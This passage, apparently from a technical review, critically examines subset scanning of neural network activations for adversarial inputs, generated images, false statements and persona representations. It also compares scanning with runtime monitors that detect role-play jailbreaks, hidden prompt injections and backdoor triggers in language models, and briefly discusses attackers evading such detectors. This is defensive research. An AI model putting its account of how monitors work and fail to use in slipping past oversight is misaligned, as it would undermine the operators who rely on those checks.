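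The autoencoder results avoid this problem because Cintas and colleagues scanned each layer separately. These results are better evidence that altered images produce fewer large activations in some deep layers, although the filter on the altered group may have contributed to the difference.

Other networks don't follow the same order. In DeepSpeech, the layer with an AUROC of 0.038 comes just before the layer with 0.982 in the study's list, which doesn't fit well with a steady change from excess to suppression. Detection was better in early layers in three of the four optical flow networks, but it improved with depth in FlowNetC. Earlier research had found that FlowNetC amplifies a patch's effect in its later layers. Interference may occur in some networks, but it doesn't provide a general rule for choosing a layer.

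A direct test would compare each altered image with its original. If the hypothesis is right, the deep nodes that lose activation should mainly be those that the original activated strongly, and a lower-tail scan should detect the loss. A researcher could then restore the anomalous shallow nodes to their original values and see whether the deep activations return. Repeating the comparison with random noise of the same size would show whether the suppression is specific to attacks or happens whenever an image is slightly degraded.

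### Detection at a low false-alarm rate

These studies report AUROCs, but an operator needs to know what share of attacks a detector catches at a tolerable false-alarm rate. The table converts four of the published AUROCs into detection rates at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The conversion assumes that the scores of clean and altered inputs follow bell curves of equal width, which may not be true of real scores.

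| Test | AUROC | Attacks detected at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech, LibriSpeech, best layer | 0.982 | 74% |
| CIFAR-10, fast gradient sign, 2018 | 0.942 | 46% |
| CIFAR-10, Basic Iterative Method, 2018 | 0.876 | 24% |
| Lingvo, best layer | 0.755 | 9% |

If 100 out of 100,000 images were altered, a detector with an AUROC of 0.942 would catch about 46 of them and wrongly flag about 1,000 unaltered images, so fewer than one in 20 flagged images would be altered.

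Cintas and colleagues had 1,500 clean images, enough to directly estimate the detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate. The optical flow study had only 50 clean pairs, which is too few because a single false alarm makes the rate 2%.

The tests are also dated. The autoencoder for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST had only 4,385 parameters (the numbers a network adjusts during training). The fast gradient sign method dates from 2014 and makes cruder changes than later attacks. When Akumu and colleagues checked in December 2023 that histograms preserve detection power, they again used MNIST digits altered with that method. In the 2018 test, the scan could hardly detect the attack that made the smallest changes, so good results against older attacks are weak evidence that it would detect newer ones.

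### Attackers who know about the detector

None of these tests involved an attacker who knew about the scan and tried to avoid it. In the autoencoder study, the attacks were designed to fool a separate classifier, without accounting for the autoencoder. The optical flow attacks were designed only to disrupt the motion estimates.

According to the audio study, an attacker who knew the scoring function and α_max might be able to keep the p-values close to uniform, but this would take an enormous amount of computing. The attack on Lingvo already took about ten hours per recording on two graphics processors. The study also suggests choosing α_max at random, so that an attacker could not prepare for a single value.

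These arguments are plausible, but the study did not test such an attack. Its estimate of the computation required assumes 2020 hardware and one particular way of evading the scan, and an attacker might find a way that requires less. Other detectors of altered images have performed well against attacks that weren't designed to evade them, then failed against attacks that were. The published AUROCs therefore apply to attackers who don't know the detector exists or don't try to evade it.

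## Applying it to generative and language models

A generative model produces images or text instead of choosing a label. Researchers have scanned the activations of such models to identify generated images and to test whether a language model responds differently to, for example, true and false statements. For both uses, the operator must decide which activations to scan and what counts as normal.

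### Which activations to read

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, and the discriminator is trained to tell generated images from real ones. The generator doesn't take images as input, so an operator checking an image of unknown origin has to scan the discriminator or another classifier. To study how the model produces images, the operator can scan the generator and record background activations while the generator produces ordinary images.

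Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has its own activations in every layer. A sentence of 12 tokens has 49,152 activations in a layer of 4,096 nodes. Longer sentences have more activations, but scanning requires a list of the same length for every sentence.

Models such as OPT and Llama process text from left to right, so a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. In the false statement "Surrey is a city in Kenya", nothing is wrong until the last word. Averaging over all the tokens would dilute the evidence, so scans usually use the last token's activations. These also depend on the token itself, so a scan could flag a missing full stop as an anomaly unless the background and test sentences have the same format.

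### What counts as normal

A scan detects any difference from the background, which may not be the one the operator is looking for. Rateike and colleagues scanned for stereotypes with StereoSet, a collection of sentences that people labelled as stereotypical, anti-stereotypical or unrelated to their context. They used unrelated sentences as the background and stereotypes as the anomalies, so the scan may have separated sentences that fit their context from sentences that don't. Scanning the anti-stereotypical sentences too would have shown whether it responded to stereotypes in particular.

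A language model's normal activations also depend on its instructions. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that a model represents the same trait, such as assertiveness, differently when prompted to play a different character. Scanning against a background recorded from a default assistant could therefore flag harmless role-play as anomalous.

### Detecting generated images

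*Pattern Detection in the Activation Space for Identifying Synthesized Content* tested images from four GANs. DCGAN produced handwritten digits, PGGAN produced whole faces, StarGAN edited features of real faces such as hair colour, and CycleGAN turned horses into zebras. For the first three, the background was 5,000 real images, and the test images came from 1,000 other real images and 1,500 generated ones.

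The table gives AUROCs for edited faces in the convolutional layers of StarGAN's discriminator:

| Layer | Batches, 50% edited | Batches, 20% edited | Single images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.478 | 0.225 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.351 |
| 3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.961 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 5 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| 6 | 1.000 | 0.888 | 0.258 |

In the first layer, an edited face scored lower than a real one in about three-quarters of pairs, yet batches that were half edited always scored higher than batches of only real faces. Averaging the single-image scores over each batch would have made the half-edited batches score lower. Edited faces probably have fewer large activations than real ones, but have them at the same nodes as one another. This is good evidence that searching for shared nodes can find patterns that counting large activations misses.

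The DCGAN tests also compared two scores on single images. In the second convolutional layer, Berk-Jones had an AUROC of 0.956 and Higher Criticism had 0.661.

The study compares the scan with two other detectors, FakeSpotter, which monitors average activations in each layer, and AutoGAN, which learns from simulated fakes:

| Detector | AUROC, PGGAN faces | AUROC, StarGAN edits |
|---|---|---|
| FakeSpotter | 0.985 | 0.881 |
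| AutoGAN | 0.948 | 0.656 |
| Scan of single images | 0.950 | 0.999 |
| Scan of batches | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The paper concludes that the scan consistently outperformed both detectors, but for PGGAN this holds only when the scan is run on whole batches. FakeSpotter did better on single PGGAN faces. It was also better at identifying the generated faces, with a precision of 0.986 and a recall of 0.987, compared with 0.941 and 0.900 for the scan.

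The scan itself needs no labelled fakes, but the discriminator it scans was trained on its generator's images. When the source of the images is unknown, the operator can scan a general fake-image classifier instead. Scanning two such classifiers gave AUROCs of 0.941 and 0.994 for batches. Both classifiers were more than 91% accurate on test images, so averaging their outputs over a batch might have worked as well, but the study does not report that baseline.

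All four GANs date from 2015 to 2018. Many newer image generators, including diffusion models, have no discriminator to scan.

### Images that people judged creative

The 2021 version of *Towards Creativity Characterization of Generative Models via Group-based Subset Scanning* scanned the decoder of a variational autoencoder, a network that can turn random numbers into new images. A modified "creative" decoder identifies nodes that are usually quiet on the training data and switches some of them on while producing an image.

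Nine people labelled 500 images from each of two collections, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, as "not novel or creative", "novel but not creative", "creative" or "inconclusive". A label counted if at least four people agreed on it. The background was 250 outputs of the ordinary decoder, and the test images included 100 ordinary outputs and 100 that the raters had labelled creative. The 2022 version added a third collection that combines the first two.

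| Images | Pixels, batches 10% creative | Activations, batches 10% creative | Activations, single images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.791 | 0.972 | 0.531 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.743 | 0.962 | 0.596 |
| Combined | 0.713 | 0.949 | 0.626 |

These AUROCs are weak evidence that the scan detects creativity. The modified decoder switches on quiet nodes, and the scan looks for nodes with unusually large activations, so the scan may be detecting the modification rather than creativity. The tests also left out images labelled "novel but not creative", which would have shown whether the scan responds to creativity or only to novelty.

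The 2022 version also scanned ArtGAN, which generates paintings. The scan's AUROC was 0.913 in the better of two layers for batches with half their images from a modified generator, and 0.528 for single images. Ten volunteers then judged three sets of 11 images selected with the scan's help, and on average they rated 78% of the images creative. The study gives no corresponding figure for randomly chosen images, so it is unclear whether the scan improved the selection.

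### True and false statements in language models

Rateike and colleagues scanned BERT, which has 12 layers, and OPT, which has 32 layers of 4,096 nodes each. They fed the models ready-made sentences and recorded the activations. They call the false statements "hallucinations", although the models did not produce them.

The sentences came from a collection of 7,573 true and false statements about cities. The researchers used half of the true statements as the background and the other half as normal test sentences, sampling 1,500 for each group. They drew ten random test sets of 800 statements, 10% of them false, and tried ten thresholds from 0.05 to 0.5.

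The researchers call the method weakly supervised because it needs examples known to be normal but no labelled anomalies. Someone still has to verify that the background statements are true. Labels also influenced the settings, since the researchers chose the number of passes for the two-sided scan (three) that performed best.

For comparison, they trained a classifier on the activations of 1,739 false and 1,688 true statements about other topics, such as animals and inventions. The table gives average results, and the last column is calculated from the published figures.

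| Model and layer | Method | Precision | False statements flagged | True statements flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, layer 12 | Classifier | 0.13 | 43% | 32% |
| BERT, layer 12 | Separate upper-tail and lower-tail scans | 0.07 | 47% | 72% |
| BERT, layer 12 | Two-sided scan, three passes | 0.09 | 39% | 47% |
| OPT, layer 20 | Classifier | 0.33 | 74% | 17% |
| OPT, layer 20 | Separate upper-tail and lower-tail scans | 0.45 | 61% | 8% |
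| OPT, layer 20 | Two-sided scan, three passes | 0.16 | 73% | 45% |
| OPT, layer 24 | Classifier | 0.27 | 75% | 22% |
| OPT, layer 24 | Separate upper-tail and lower-tail scans | 0.69 | 42% | 4% |
| OPT, layer 24 | Two-sided scan, three passes | 0.15 | 69% | 45% |

In BERT, both scans flagged true statements more often than false ones. Rateike and colleagues think the poor results of all three methods suggest that BERT has little capacity to represent hallucinations, although they acknowledge that a scan can show the presence of a pattern but not its absence.

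In OPT, the separate scans were more precise than the classifier but found fewer false statements. The researchers conclude that the scan performs comparably to a supervised classifier. However, the scan's background consisted of statements about cities, while the classifier's training data included none. The classifier also used a fixed cut-off. A stricter one would have raised fewer false alarms and found fewer false statements, so the table does not show which method better separates true statements from false ones.

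The precision of 0.69 at layer 24 is also unstable, with a standard deviation of 0.27 across the ten test sets. Another table in the paper shows a precision of 0.19 for the same method and proportion of false statements, though the layer is not given.

When half the statements were false, the separate scans had a precision of 1.0 but found only about 26% of the false ones. The first two passes of the two-sided scan each found about a quarter of the false statements, also with no false alarms. This may be because the false statements fall into groups with different wording or subjects, and each pass finds one group. Reading the returned sentences would be a simple way to check.

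### Where personas appear

In *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025) applied the method to 14 "personas" covering personality traits, ethical theories and political views. Each persona had at least 300 statements that such a person would agree with and 300 that did not match. They fed these statements to three 32-layer language models and recorded the last token's activations.

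They first looked for the layer where matching and non-matching statements differed most, which was usually the last layer of Llama-3. For the trait of agreeableness, the distance between the two groups' centres grew from 0.4 in an early layer to 27.6 in the last. Part of this growth may come from larger activations in later layers. The silhouette score, which measures separation regardless of scale, rose only from 0.50 to 0.79.

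They then scanned that layer with non-matching statements as the background. Precision ranged from 0.77 to nearly 1.00 across the personas, and recall from 0.76 to nearly 1.00. Telling a persona apart from others on the same topic was harder, with precision between 0.42 and 0.63 for nine of the 14 personas.

Cintas and colleagues also compared the sets of nodes that the scan returned for different personas. The sets for all five ethical theories had 719 of the 4,096 nodes in common, while the sets for all four political views had 386 in common. The researchers conclude that political views have more distinct locations in the layer and that ethical theories share more of their representation.

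These overlaps mean little unless they differ from what sets of the same size would share by chance. The scan can return very large sets. In the 2023 study, a single two-sided pass over toxic text returned about 65% of the nodes. The last three columns show what random sets would share if they had the sizes given, which are assumptions chosen for illustration:

| Topic | Nodes shared by all personas | Nodes unique to one persona | Assumed size of random sets | Shared by all, random sets | Unique to one, random sets |
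|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics, 5 personas | 719 | 15 to 57 | 70% of nodes | 688 | 23 |
| Personality, 5 personas | 312 | 62 to 209 | 60% of nodes | 319 | 63 |
| Politics, 4 personas | 386 | 84 to 227 | 55% of nodes | 375 | 205 |

Random sets of these sizes would produce much the same pattern, even if no persona were related to any node. Comparing the observed overlaps with those expected by chance for sets of these sizes would show whether the pattern reflects more than size.

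The study also found little or no overlap between the nodes for ethics, personality and politics as whole topics. The design makes this likely, because the background for each topic consisted of statements from the other two. A node with larger activations for ethics than for personality will rarely also show the reverse.

### Comparison with other detectors that read activations

A supervised probe is a small classifier, often linear, trained on labelled activations. It learns the difference between the labelled groups, so it can ignore harmless novelty that a scan would flag. However, it may miss kinds of anomalies that were not in its training data.

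Other detectors use only clean inputs, as subset scanning does. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, describe one that reads every layer:

1. Take the last token's activations in each layer and subtract those in the layer before.
2. Measure how far each difference lies from its average over 200 clean examples, in standard deviations, and combine these values into one distance per layer.
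3. Combine the layers' distances into a Mahalanobis distance, which allows for the fact that some layers tend to deviate together in clean inputs.
4. Reject the input if the result exceeds a threshold set so that about 10% of clean examples would exceed it.

The third step accounts for correlation between layers but not between nodes. A layer of 4,096 nodes has about 8.4 million pairs, far too many correlations to estimate reliably from 200 examples. The method therefore relies on clean inputs, as a subset scan does, to set a threshold that allows for correlated nodes.

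Min and colleagues tested four language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The method detected 92% to 100% of one type of jailbreak, a prompt that uses role-play to get around a model's safety training. It also detected every prompt injection that hid a text instruction in the material the model was processing. Backdoors make a model misbehave when the input contains a secret trigger, and on average 0.7% to 4.2% of these attacks got through. These averages exclude two of the 56 tests, each of which let through about 77% of attacks. The method also rejected 12% to 16% of clean inputs.

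LLMScan, a supervised detector, was better at detecting jailbreaks, with AUROCs of 0.99 or more in three of four tests. Its average lead was 0.16 on Llama-3 but only 0.03 on the largest model, and it required 65 to 113 times as much computation per prompt.

| | Classifier in the 2023 study | Min and colleagues | Subset scan in the 2023 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | 1,688 true and 1,739 false statements | 200 clean examples | 1,500 true statements |
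| Storage besides the language model | Classifier weights | About 1 MB for all 32 layers of Llama-3 | About 25 MB for one layer of OPT |
| Output | A label for each input | A score for each input, with a distance for each layer | A score, a set of inputs and a set of nodes |
| Reported results | 74% of false statements found, 17% of true ones flagged (layer 20) | 92% to 100% of role-play jailbreaks found, 12% to 16% of clean inputs flagged in backdoor tests | 61% of false statements found, 8% of true ones flagged (layer 20, separate scans) |

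The storage figures are calculated at 4 bytes per number. Min and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 0.1%. Scanning a single input with 4,096 nodes against 1,500 sorted background activations needs only about 100,000 comparisons, so it should also add little time. However, the published scan of one image took 62 seconds.

The accuracy figures are not comparable because the models, inputs and tasks differ. Min and colleagues did not include subset scanning among their baselines. A fair test would use the same activations and clean examples for both methods, and would also include a plain count of significant nodes.

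Another approach is to choose the subset in advance. *LoRAScan* (Obidov, Guo and colleagues, 2026) looks for backdoors in adapters, which are small add-ons that specialise a language model. Its detector monitors the 5% of adapter sites whose activations vary least on clean prompts. The paper reports that it rejected 98.49% of malicious inputs and that monitoring this subset worked considerably better than monitoring every site. This supports the idea that anomalies can be concentrated in a small part of a network. Fixing the subset also avoids the high scores that arise by chance when a detector searches for a new subset for every input, but it would miss an anomaly outside the chosen sites.

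### From anomalous nodes to causes

A scan returns nodes with unusual activations, but it does not show that the model uses them to produce the behaviour. The nodes may respond to wording that happens to accompany the behaviour, or some may be in the set by chance. Rateike and colleagues nevertheless describe the returned nodes as "pivotal" and suggest fine-tuning them to reduce bias.

Finding the same nodes across test sets doesn't rule this out. Rateike and colleagues found many nodes that the scan returned for at least nine of ten random test sets. But there were more such nodes when only 10% of the statements were false, where the scan was least accurate, than when half or more were false. The scan compared all ten test sets with the same background, so a chance flaw in that background could have made the same nodes look anomalous every time.

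Cintas and colleagues report another check, in which a classifier using only the returned nodes identified personas as well as one using the whole layer. The returned nodes therefore contain enough information to recognise a persona, but a random set of the same size might do equally well, since information in a layer is often spread over many nodes.

Intervening on the nodes would be a more direct test. A researcher could set the returned nodes to typical background values while the model runs and see whether the behaviour weakens, then set them to their anomalous values on a normal input and see whether the behaviour appears. Repeating this with random sets of the same number of nodes would show whether these particular nodes matter. A scan that returns more than half the layer is poorly suited to this test, because replacing that many activations would probably disrupt almost anything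 the model does.

Neither the 2023 study nor the persona study reports such a test. Cintas and colleagues say they did not edit activations, and they leave controlled changes to the returned nodes for future work.

Researchers have used methods other than subset scanning to locate parts of language models and intervene on them. *Steering at the Source* identifies three attention heads, components that pass information between tokens, and reports that changing only these gives robust control over persona and style. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* trains linear probes to predict which tasks a model will choose, then changes activations along the direction found with the probes.

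Interventions can also point to different layers from the ones where activations differ most. Poonia and Jain, in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, copied activations between runs of a model to see which ones affected its answers. They found that early layers process the persona's description and that middle-layer attention uses the result to shape the output. Cintas and colleagues found the largest activation differences in the final third of the layers. Both results can be right because Poonia and Jain told a model to adopt a persona, while Cintas and colleagues gave a model statements to read. A difference that arises early can also grow in later layers, so the layer where it is easiest to detect need not be the best one for an intervention.

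In the creativity studies, the researchers know which nodes the modified decoder switched on. They could easily test how well the scan locates a known cause by scanning the layer that contains those nodes and counting how many of them it returns. The published results compare the returned sets for different kinds of image but do not include this count.
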